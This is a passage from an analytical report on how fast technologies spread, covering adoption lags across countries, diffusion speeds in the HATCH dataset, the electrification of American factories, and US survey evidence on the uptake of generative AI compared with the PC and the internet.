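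But truncation can hide long lags only where a technology has yet to arrive. Fink and colleagues have usable estimates of the mobile phone lag for 71 countries, nearly all of them 19 years or less. Even in the worst case, where none of the other 68 countries in the sample had ever received a mobile phone, just over half of the 139 would have had it within 19 years. For the telephone, half of the usable estimates are above 54 years. The telephone figures are weak because 90 of the 139 countries failed the filter, but the difference is very large.

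The estimates for 4G cover too few countries for a similar calculation. But 4G coverage has largely levelled off worldwide, according to Fink and colleagues' chapter in WIPO's report, which leaves few countries still waiting for it. 5G reached half of the world's population in under five years.

Adoption lags have therefore almost certainly shortened, at least for communication technologies. The size of the change is much less certain, and there is little evidence of a new acceleration since 1990.

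### Earlier arrival, thinner use

Countries have become more alike in how soon they adopt new technologies, but Comin and Mestieri find that the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. They measure intensity of use relative to the Western average, after allowing for income and date of arrival. In their fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did. That figure falls by 0.5% for each later year of invention, reaching about 24% for a technology invented in 1983.

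Comin and Mestieri put the trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a model of economic growth. Between 1820 and 2000, the income gap between Western countries and the rest widened by a factor of 3.9. In the model it widens by a factor of 2.95, about three quarters of the actual increase. Differences in lags explain roughly half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence. When intensity of use is held at its pre-industrial level, the income gap in 2000 is almost the same as in 1820. The model leaves out much else, but its results suggest that getting a technology early does little for a country's income if few people then use it much.

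Fink and colleagues put average use in developing economies at 53% of the advanced level. That figure is too high because it averages all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 for the advanced economies themselves, which average 100% by construction. Without those, the average is about 43%, close to the 44% the paper gives elsewhere. Comin and Mestieri's equivalent average has the same problem and falls from 47% to about 36% with the same correction.

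The two studies also disagree about the trend. Among technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues still find divergence, but at a slower rate of 0.29% for each later year of invention. Among those invented after 1990, they find convergence of 1.2% a year and suggest that digital technologies may be closing the gap. When they pool all the technologies, they find no clear trend in developing economies.

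The convergence after 1990 again depends on the three mobile networks. The estimate for 4G is 135% of the advanced level, but the underlying data count people who could connect, not those who do, so it cannot mean that people in poorer countries use 4G a third more than people in rich ones. The internet, which the researchers measured differently, stands at 44% even with the advanced economies included in the average. Wind power is a better example of convergence, since its data record electricity actually generated, and its average is 99%. But it is only one technology, and Comin and Mestieri's finding of divergence remains better supported for technologies whose use researchers can measure.

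### What a shorter lag does to the time for making rules

When a country adopted a technology late, its government could see what problems the technology had caused elsewhere and copy the rules that worked. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends give a rough estimate of how much this warning time has shrunk. The typical non-Western country adopted a technology invented in 1820 about 42 years after the typical Western one. For a technology invented in 1983, the gap was about three years, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a law.

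For AI chatbots, the lag was even shorter than those three years, and close to zero almost everywhere. WIPO reports that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. Unlike a steamship, a chatbot on a website doesn't have to be brought into each country separately, so a government that wants rules in force before a chatbot arrives has to write them before it is released.

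However, a country where few people use AI heavily may have years longer to prepare, though only for effects that build up with heavy use, such as changes in employment.

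## Once a technology has arrived, does it spread faster than before?

With a shorter adoption lag, a technology reaches a country sooner, but people there may still take decades to adopt it. Researchers compare diffusion speeds (k) or growth durations to see whether this later stage has also become faster, meaning that adoption grows more steeply after the technology arrives.

Greene and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset, which holds 5,990 national series on 130 technologies, from canals to podcasts, in 228 countries. They kept the 1,750 series in which a logistic curve explained at least 95% of the variation and its growth rate, k, was plausible. The median k of these series is 0.16. The journal posted the paper before editing it, and the methods section gives different totals (1,555 of 5,599), but the breakdowns by trait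 add up to 1,750.

Newer technologies have steeper curves. The median k rises from 0.10 for the oldest technology, first sold in 1743, to 0.61 for the newest, first sold in 2011, so the growth duration falls from 44 years to 7.2. On average, k is about 0.02 higher for each decade later that a technology went on sale. An increase of that size shortens the growth duration less when k is already high. Going from 0.16 to 0.18 shortens it by three years, while going from 0.59 to 0.61 shortens it by three months.

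The trend is much better established for old technologies than for recent ones. Half of the series with a known date cover technologies first sold by 1887, and three quarters cover those first sold by 1936. A trend line that bends upward fits the data better than a straight one, which suggests that the newest technologies have spread faster than a straight trend would predict, but the evidence for that part of the line comes from few technologies. Technologies with records from many countries also have more influence on the trend. When Greene and colleagues gave each technology a single value, its median across countries, the yearly rise in k was about half as large, though still statistically significant.

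Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues (2025), in *Technological progress at national level*, analysed a smaller dataset of 27 technologies and also found that diffusion had sped up, especially for information and communication technology. They found that countries that adopt late often have steeper adoption curves than the pioneers, because they can imitate and face less risk. If so, a late country may have less time between its first users and widespread use than the pioneers had. Hybrid corn was an exception, reaching Alabama twelve years after Iowa and then following an adoption curve half as steep.

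### Which traits go with speed

Greene and colleagues sorted the technologies by several traits. The table gives the median k for each group, with the growth duration it implies.

| Trait | Group | Median k | Growth duration in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simple | 0.19 | 23 |
| | Design-intensive | 0.15 | 29 |
| | Complex | 0.12 | 37 |
| Customisation | Standardised or mass-customised | 0.19 | 23 |
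| | Customised for each user | 0.11 | 40 |
| Replaces an older technology | No | 0.22 | 20 |
| | Yes | 0.13 | 34 |
| Main adopters | Individuals | 0.22 | 20 |
| | Firms | 0.16 | 27 |
| | Both | 0.12 | 37 |

Small, cheap technologies also spread faster. Greene and colleagues measure this by the price of one unit in its first year on the market, and a price ten times higher is associated with a k about 0.02 lower. Technologies that need less material per dollar of value also spread faster, as do short-lived ones, whose users have to decide more often whether to buy again. Each of these relationships explains only 6 or 7% of the variation in k, and the most expensive and material-heavy technologies spread slightly faster than those just below them in price and material use.

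Technologies that replaced an older one spread more slowly, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Technologies sold to both individuals and firms spread the slowest of the three adopter groups, though the researchers had expected them to spread fastest because they have two markets. Only 19 technologies are in that group, however, so the result may reflect the particular technologies in it.

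Individuals adopt technologies more slowly than firms when unit price is held constant. They seem to adopt faster mainly because the things they buy are small and cheap. Among technologies that mainly firms adopt, price, material use and lifetime have no significant relationship with adoption speed, so something else must hold firms back.

National differences explain even less of the variation in k. State capacity accounts for 2% of it, and research spending and public attitudes to technology have no significant relationship with k. Curves are steeper in democracies, with a median k of 0.21 against 0.14 elsewhere, but the difference does not hold consistently for individual technologies.

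No combination of traits, dates and national characteristics explains more than 32% of the variation in k, the steepness of the adoption curve, and the year of first sale alone explains 27%. Traits are therefore a weak guide to any single case. For example, a quarter of the curves for complex technologies have a k above 0.21, steeper than the median curve for simple ones. Even digital technologies, with a median k of 0.26, typically took 17 years to go from 10% to 90% of their ceiling in a country.

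### Problems with the data

Greene and colleagues warn that the HATCH dataset has a survivorship bias. Statistical agencies also collect more kinds of data than they used to. The older technologies in the dataset may therefore be unusually radical and complex, such as railways, while the newer ones include minor products whose nineteenth-century equivalents nobody recorded. That would make old technologies look slower to spread than they were.

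Greene and colleagues do not test the effect of any particular policy, and they note that regulation can slow a technology as well as speed it up.

The series also measure different things: market shares, yearly production, installed capacity or numbers of units. Tankwa (2026) argues that analysts should not treat such measures as interchangeable. Suppose the number of homes with a washing machine follows a logistic curve, and each home buys one machine. Yearly sales then peak when half of the eventual owners have bought. Sales take about 2.98/k years to go from 10% to 90% of their peak, while ownership takes 4.39/k years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, so the same product appears to spread in about a third less time when measured by sales. If researchers more often measure recent technologies by sales and old ones by ownership, some of the measured acceleration is due to the difference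 in measures.

A problem related to truncation arises when a technology is still spreading. A fitted curve then tends to put the ceiling too low, which makes k too high. This may partly explain why energy supply has the same median k as digital technology, 0.26, since solar and wind power are still growing. Greene and colleagues found that the trend holds when they allow for the number of years in each series, which helps, but a long series can also be unfinished.

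### Changed times or a changed mix?

The average k can rise even if no kind of technology spreads any faster, because the mix of technologies can shift toward kinds that spread quickly. Suppose that every infrastructure technology has a k of 0.08 and every digital one a k of 0.26, the medians for those groups in HATCH. If infrastructure makes up 80% of the technologies in one period and 20% in the next, the average k rises from about 0.12 to 0.22, and the growth duration at that average falls from 38 years to 20.

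In HATCH, technologies that went on sale later tend to have cheaper units (a correlation of −0.5) and shorter lifetimes (−0.31). Greene and colleagues therefore compared technologies with similar unit prices but different dates, and the newer ones still spread faster. The same was true when they held material use constant, and when they held lifetime constant.

These controls show that none of the three traits alone accounts for the whole trend. Greene and colleagues tested the traits separately, so we don't know how much of the trend would remain if all three were held constant together. They also use the price in a product's first year, so a product that starts expensive and soon becomes cheap counts as expensive. Their combined models control for state capacity but not income, because the two are too closely correlated to separate. Later technologies have mostly spread among richer people,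 so some of the apparent effect of date may be an effect of income.

Income is central to an older study of a narrower group of products, *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000), which examined 31 electrical durables, such as televisions and video recorders, in American homes between 1923 and 1996. Van den Bulte fitted logistic curves to all 31 products at once, estimating the ceiling and speed of each product's adoption together, and then related differences in speed to economic conditions, the population and the nature of the product.

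The average diffusion speed, k, was about 0.48 and rose by about 0.09 each decade. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and one that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years. Diffusion speed therefore doubled in 34 years, growing 2% a year. In HATCH, k rose from 0.10 in 1743 to 0.61 in 2011, or about 0.7% a year. American households in the decades after the war were an especially favourable case, so their rate of acceleration is a poor guide to technology in general.

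Van den Bulte found that three changes explained almost all the differences in speed. Purchasing power grew over the period, with ups and downs caused by unemployment, and the population changed. The products also changed. Video recorders and personal computers, which came in several competing standards and spread fast, appeared only late in the period. After accounting for these changes, Van den Bulte found no remaining trend, so there was no need to suppose that consumers had become keener on new products.

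Products that needed a large investment in infrastructure, such as radio, television and mobile phones, also spread faster than others once they had reached 5% of homes. One explanation is that much of the infrastructure has been built by then. Broadcasters, for example, have to build stations before anyone has much reason to buy a radio. Epoch AI's analysis of similar household data fits this explanation, since the time to reach 10% of homes had not fallen while the time to reach 70% had.

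Van den Bulte studied only 31 products, over decades when income rose fairly steadily, so the method cannot cleanly separate the effect of income from that of everything else that changed. Even so, changing conditions and a changing mix of products both seem to have mattered. Richer buyers would make almost any consumer product spread faster, while a growing share of small, cheap products raises the average speed without making power stations spread any faster. Tankwa and colleagues found that speeds rose even within information technology, which suggests that the changing mix does not explain all of the acceleration.

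In the HATCH dataset, the year a technology first went on sale predicts how fast it spreads better than its price, material use or lifetime does, but it explains only slightly more than a quarter of the variation. Adding other traits improves the prediction only a little, so a regulator cannot accurately forecast how long a new technology's growth will last.

### The electrification of factories

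The best-known explanation of why firms are slow to change comes from the economic historian Paul David. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, his 1990 paper, compared computers with electric motors and tried to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). David noted that in 1900, about two decades after Edison's lamp and first generating station, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

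Electric motors had to replace a system of shafts and belts, which Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. One large steam engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each factory floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The entire system turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

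Factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a motor and keeping the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off the groups they were not using, which typically saved 20 to 25% of their coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

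The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, but it made the shafts unnecessary. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved a shorter distance. Cranes could travel overhead, and builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker, summing up manufacturers' reports, put the typical gain in output at 20 to 30% or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. The manufacturers made these estimates themselves, and the satisfied ones were probably the most likely to report, but even a much smaller gain would have outweighed the saving on coal.

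Electric motors' share of the power capacity in American factories rose from under 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth duration of 31 years and a k of about 0.14, close to the median of 0.16 for technologies that firms adopt in HATCH. Electrification was therefore about as slow as is typical for such technologies, though Devine considers it perhaps the fastest and most complete change in energy use of its time.

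David's main explanation for the delay was that owners had no reason to scrap factories that still worked. A new layout paid off mostly in a new building, so unit drive spread as fast as firms replaced their buildings. The new designs also couldn't spread widely until enough architects and engineers had gained experience with them, one industry after another.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add causes from outside the factory. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour scarce, and by the 1920s industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices, which gave firms a strong reason to reorganise. Investment conditions were also good that decade. For some three decades, manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than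 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

About half of factory power was already electric by the time the surge began. A count of motors would therefore have made electrification look successful long before it had much effect on what factories produced. Some scholars doubted that computers would follow the same path as motors, and David later answered them with further evidence. But electrification is only one historical case, and several other causes also shaped it, so it cannot show how long the next reorganisation will take.

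### Chatbots and AI systems in organisations

Chatbots have most of the traits of technologies that spread quickly. They cost a new user little or nothing, and everybody gets the same product. People can try one without giving up an older tool, and subscribers can decide each month whether to keep paying. Chatbots are also simple to use, however complex the model behind them.

The data centres that run chatbots, by contrast, are large, expensive and complex, and they need a great deal of material. Millions of people can try a chatbot while using little computing power, but growth in heavy use may depend on how fast companies can build data centres. These are closer to infrastructure, the category that spreads most slowly in HATCH. Both individuals and firms also buy AI, and in HATCH technologies with both kinds of adopter spread more slowly than those with mainly one.

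AI systems used inside organisations lack several traits that make chatbots spread. Firms often have to adapt them to their files, software and security rules. The systems also take over work that employees already do in an established way, so managers have to change who does what and who checks the results. Among the firm technologies in HATCH, cheaper ones have not tended to spread faster, and there is no obvious reason to expect a cheap AI model to be an exception.

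*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from Codex, OpenAI's tool for multi-step tasks such as writing and testing software. By June 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, against 17.3% of users with accounts through an organisation and nearly all of OpenAI's own staff. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, use would be similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute the gaps to context, such as access to files, the skills of the workforce and procedures for reviewing work. Part of the gap must also exist because software developers have far more use for a coding tool than most individual subscribers do.

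Other studies also suggest that a firm's earlier investments affect whether it adopts AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, with those that had not. The buyers were larger and spent more heavily on research and on administration and sales, which the researchers take as a sign of earlier investment in organisation and skills. However, some non-buyers probably used a competing AI product. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) reports that firms that adopted remote work went on to hire technical staff and improve coordination, and that these capabilities made them more likely to adopt generative AI. The study identifies adopters by mentions of AI skills in job advertisements, so it misses firms that use AI without hiring for it.

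The effects on output have been slower to appear. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports modest effects of generative AI on productivity and employment in labour force surveys and administrative records, and larger effects in experiments on particular tasks. The review suggests that firms need time to reorganise, and that training needs and company policies delay or restrict use. This pattern resembles the early decades of factory electrification, but it would also appear if the gains in experiments did not carry over to ordinary work.

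The process could be much shorter for AI than for the electric motor, because a firm can try a new way of working with software in a few weeks and abandon it if it fails, whereas a factory owner had to put up a building. OpenAI released the first version of Codex in April 2025. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the text and code, measured in tokens, that OpenAI's staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. But OpenAI makes the tool, sets no limit on its use and employs people who know it well. Firms without those advantages still have to rewrite their permissions, train their staff and decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes.

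## How fast is generative AI spreading?

Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The most detailed record of its spread comes from the United States, where the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed people aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. The share who used generative AI rose from 45% in the first survey to 62% in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which reprints the economists' summary. Over the same period, the share of workers who used it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%.

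Both figures measure adoption, not intensity of use. Estimates depend heavily on how a survey defines "use", and those from other surveys range from a fifth of firms to two thirds of adults.

### What counts as using it

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) explain that the Real-Time Population Survey copies the wording of an old government survey so that they can compare AI with earlier technologies. In October 1984 the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official employment figures, began asking workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The new survey asks, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar question about use outside work.

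Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user. Neither question specifies a period or a minimum amount of use, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe every other month can count the same as a programmer who uses one all day. Follow-up questions cover how many days users used AI in the previous week, and for how long on those days.

Respondents first read a definition of generative AI that names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, then say whether they have heard of it. In 2024, the quarter who had not heard of it skipped the remaining questions. The survey counts them as non-users, even if some had used an AI feature without knowing the term.

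About 5,000 people answer the survey each quarter. They belong to a commercial online panel and receive a small payment. People who join such panels may be more comfortable with technology than the average American, so Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by post and included those without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year, so the panel does not seem to inflate the count by much.

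The adoption rate is still uncertain by several percentage points. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which first reported the results, put use in August 2024 at 39.4%. The current series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts it at 44.6% for the same quarter. This 5.2-point revision equals nearly a third of all the growth in adoption since then.

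### A steady climb

Overall use has grown by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points a quarter, or about 10 points a year. It rose by 7.2 points between August 2024 and May 2025 and by another 7.2 between August 2025 and May 2026, so it grew at the same pace in both periods.

The share of workers using generative AI for work fell from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024, then grew for six quarters, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. With just over 3,000 workers in each sample, a fall of that size is about the most that chance alone would produce. Use outside work rose from 46% in the second quarter of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

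The amount of work people do with AI is much smaller. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the St. Louis Fed's data service, reports that the share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours that AI saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

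According to the FRED Blog, more people are using AI, and existing users are using it more. Most of the growth comes from the larger number of users. The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose 39%, from 28.2% to 39.2%, while assisted hours per weekly user rose by only about 11%. For someone working a 40-hour week, that is an increase from a little under six assisted hours to about six and a half.

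Reported time savings also grew more slowly than use. Respondents reported saving about 23 minutes per hour of work with AI in 2024 and about 21 in 2026, although the models had improved greatly in between. Newer users may be less skilled, or people may now give AI harder tasks. The figures are also unreliable, because respondents have to estimate how much longer their work would have taken without AI, which few people can know.

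Estimates of the share of work hours assisted by generative AI have also changed. The first, for August 2024, was 0.5–3.5%. Bick and colleagues later estimated 1–5% for the second half of 2024, then widened the range to 1–7% in an October 2025 revision. The 4.1% in the current series is near the middle of that range.

### Widespread but shallow

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures which parts of their jobs people use AI for. It draws on O*NET, an American government database of about 2,000 detailed work tasks. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers asked nearly 14,000 workers for their occupation and showed them the ten tasks that O*NET rates as most important in it. Workers then said which of these tasks they performed and which of those AI regularly helped with. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers performing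 it who regularly use AI for it.

AI use is widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who perform them use AI for them. More than half of workers use AI in 40% of occupations, but adoption exceeds 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks. The task with the highest adoption, reading documents to gather technical information, reaches 61%.

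The 3% figure is less stark than it sounds, because on average over the four surveys only about 42% of workers used AI for their jobs at all. A task could pass 50% only if it belonged mainly to occupations where use is common. The contrast between occupations and tasks is better evidence. For example, 85% of information security analysts use AI, but people in such occupations use it for different parts of the job, and no single task explains the high rate.

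AI has also spread in occupations where forecasters did not expect it. Researchers' "exposure" scores, which predict how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption between occupations. One common score predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but 17% do. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted rate. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and the cost of errors limit use in some jobs, while workers who can decide how to do their work often find uses for AI.

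Among people in the same occupation or doing the same task, exposure scores, age, education and sex do little to predict who uses AI. Experience is a better predictor, since workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. That could be because enthusiasts started early. However, Bick and colleagues found that influences that push people to use AI at work also predict use outside work, which suggests that people carry skills learned on one task to others. If so, people will use AI for more tasks even after the number of users levels off.

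Chat records from AI companies make AI use look narrower than it is. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have sorted chats into O*NET tasks, and more than 15% of OpenAI's chats fall under editing written materials, a task listed only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to improve a contract is drafting a legal document, but a classifier given only the text will probably label it editing. The ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of AI use in the chat records but only 22% in the survey. Chat records also contain nothing about people who don't use AI.

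In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there, according to Gallup's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why other counts run from a fifth to two thirds

The Census Bureau's biweekly business survey found that 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) puts weekly use at 65% of adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), a poll for Epoch AI, both put it at about half.

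| Source | Date | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | August 2026 | An employee who uses AI at work daily | 16% |
| Census Bureau, in Allen | December 2025 | A firm that uses AI in any business function | 18% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | An employee who uses AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | A worker aged 18 to 64 who uses generative AI for the job | 45% |
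| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | An adult who uses AI chatbots | 49% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | An adult who used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | An employee who uses AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | A person aged 18 to 64 who uses generative AI for any purpose | 62% |
| Edison Research | May 2026 | An adult who used an AI chatbot in the past week | 65% |
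| Survey of executives, in Allen | November 2025 | A worker whose firm uses AI | 78% |

Allen attributes most of the gap between the 18% and the 78% to the unit each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If every one of those firms used AI and no smaller firm did, adoption would be 0.9% in a count of firms and 56% in a count weighted by employees. More than half of all firms have fewer than five employees, so the Census figure mostly describes very small businesses.

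The two counts are easy to confuse. Gallup found in August 2026 that 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, then restated this on its page as 49% of organisations. The executives' 78% may be too high, because Allen notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The 78% covers any kind of AI, and the figure for large language models alone is 54%.

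The wording of a survey question can matter as much as the unit. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. By Allen's figures, the old question gave a rate of about 9.6% in September 2025, up 3.9 points in a year, and the new one gave about 18% three months later. In manufacturing, where a firm might use AI for its accounts but not on the production line, the reported rate rose by 159%. Plotting the two series as one line would show a surge that came mostly from the change in wording.

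Questions about frequency are even less reliable. Pew found in February 2026 that 24% of adults used chatbots daily. In the Epoch AI poll a month later, people were asked how many days they had used AI in the past week, and only 8% said at least six (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Pew asked about habits, and people may describe themselves as daily users even if they skip several days. In the Epoch AI poll, 62% of weekly users did only one or two quick tasks even on the day they used AI most (Ipsos, 2026).

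Surprisingly, Edison counts more users in a single week than Bick and colleagues count with no time limit, even though Edison includes people over 65, who tend to use AI less. A likely reason is that Edison asks about named products, including Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, which are built into services people already use. Somebody who has tapped the Meta AI button in a messaging app may recognise the name without thinking of it as generative AI.

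The figure is higher still when it includes use by anyone in the household. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens by reporting this as the share of Americans who had used AI.

Some estimates still disagree after allowing for all this. Pew found in October 2025 that roughly one in five workers used AI on the job, as cited in Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. Bick and colleagues found 37% that August and 41% in November, so timing cannot explain the gap.

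### The most recent figures

Several polls suggest that AI use rose quickly in the middle of 2026. Edison found that weekly use rose from 52% in February to 65% in May. The samples were small (991 and 1,030 people), and the margin of error in May was 3.6 points, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly*. The true rise could therefore have been anywhere from about 8 to 18 points. Bick and colleagues recorded a much smaller rise of 3.9 points over the same three months, though this equals their largest quarterly gain.

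Edelman reports that the share of adults who use AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Use at work changed much less. Gallup put daily use at 15% in the second quarter (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*) and 16% in August. If Edelman and Gallup are both right, most of the new daily use is personal.

Epoch AI polled 2,015 adults again in October, but the poll cannot confirm the trend because its questions and answer options changed. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the questions now refer to the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and the highest answer is "5 or more days", which groups people who used AI on five days with those who used it on six. Epoch AI warns that such changes may affect the answers.

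Surveys also now differ on whether use of generative AI at work is rising. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab monitor last updated on 18 November 2026, compares three of them. Gallup's and the Real-Time Population Survey's figures are still rising towards 50%, while a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows a fall. The two rising series outweigh the falling one, but the three together give little reason to think that use at work is accelerating.

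### Outside the United States

Comparable figures for other countries are scarce. The Stanford monitor reports a May to July 2026 survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia, Canada, Mexico and South Africa. American firms used AI the most, and Mexican and South African firms the least. The executives expect these gaps to narrow in the coming years.

Only a net 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. In most of the countries, and above all in the United States, Britain and Germany, firms forecast that fewer of them will use generative AI, but they expect to use more robotics and more machine learning for data processing. The monitor does not explain the forecast. Executives may expect other tools to replace chatbots, or may be disappointed with their first trials. The forecast also rests on firms' plans, which are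 weaker evidence than their current use.

Workers in other rich countries may use generative AI about as much as Americans do. Bick and colleagues compared their 2024 results with Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's survey of Danish workers in eleven occupations. Rates of ChatGPT use were similar in the two countries among workers of the same age, education or sex, and in the occupations that both surveys covered, though the job categories do not match exactly. Denmark has six million people and near-universal internet access, so we can infer little from it about India or Nigeria.

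In the Stanford survey, firms in the two middle-income countries use AI less than firms in the rich ones, although ChatGPT reached almost every country within days. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for older technologies, which reached poorer countries with shorter and shorter delays but were used less there. A survey of seven countries is too small to establish that AI follows this pattern.

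### AI, the PC and the internet at the same age

Bick and colleagues measure each technology's age from its first mass-market product. They date the personal computer (PC) from IBM's model of August 1981, the internet from April 1995, when the US government opened the network fully to commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular computers had already gone on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look slower. The public could use the internet from about 1989, so the 1995 date also makes internet adoption look faster.

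The survey's first report found that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet reached in about five and the PC in about twelve. The lead has since grown. AI reached 62% three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the internet took about seven years to reach 60% and the PC took nearly twenty.

The table's figures for the PC and the internet come from the 2024 paper, and its figures for AI come from the current series. The steepness k is calculated assuming a ceiling of 100%.

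| Measure | Generative AI | PC | Internet | AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, about two years after launch | 45% | No survey | 20% | Faster |
| Any use, about three years after launch | 58% | 20% | About 28% | Faster |
| Use at work, about three years after launch | 43% | 25% | No separate figure | Faster |
| Use outside work, about three years after launch | 51% | 5% | No separate figure | Much faster |
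| Steepness k, over the range given | 0.40 (45% to 62%) | 0.12 (20% to 70%) | 0.36 (20% to 60%) | Faster than the PC, similar to the internet |
| Share of work hours, about three years after launch | About 6% | Not measured | Not measured | Probably slower than the PC |

A 2024 paper described adoption at work as a tie, with 27% for AI after two years and 25% for the PC after three. By 2026, AI was well ahead. The paper's comparison also overstated PC adoption, because the 1984 survey question asked about "a computer". A clerk using a terminal connected to a mainframe would have said yes, and offices had used such terminals since long before IBM's PC.

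Generative AI's lead came from its early growth. It climbed from roughly 2% to 45% in 21 months, whereas a logistic curve with a steepness of k = 0.40 takes about nine years. Since then, it has spread at about the pace of the internet around the turn of the century, which is fast but not unprecedented. One logistic curve therefore does not describe both periods. AI's k is higher if its ceiling is below 100%, and would be about 0.57 with a ceiling of 80%.

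The PC is a good comparison in one respect, because similar people took it up. In 2024 about 40% of workers with a degree used generative AI, compared with about 20% of those without one, and the figures for computers in 1984 were nearly the same. But men use generative AI more than women do, whereas women used computers more, mainly because so many were secretaries.

### Price, devices and hours

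PCs were expensive, while many AI tools are free. If price explains AI's lead, the lead should be largest where people pay for the technology themselves. That was the pattern in 2024. AI adoption matched early PC adoption at work, where employers buy the equipment, but outside work it was 34%, compared with 5% for the PC. Bick and colleagues accept that low cost probably explains part of the speed, and warn that equal adoption does not imply equal benefits. A family that bought a computer in 1984 must have expected to benefit a good deal from it, while people can open a free website without any commitment.

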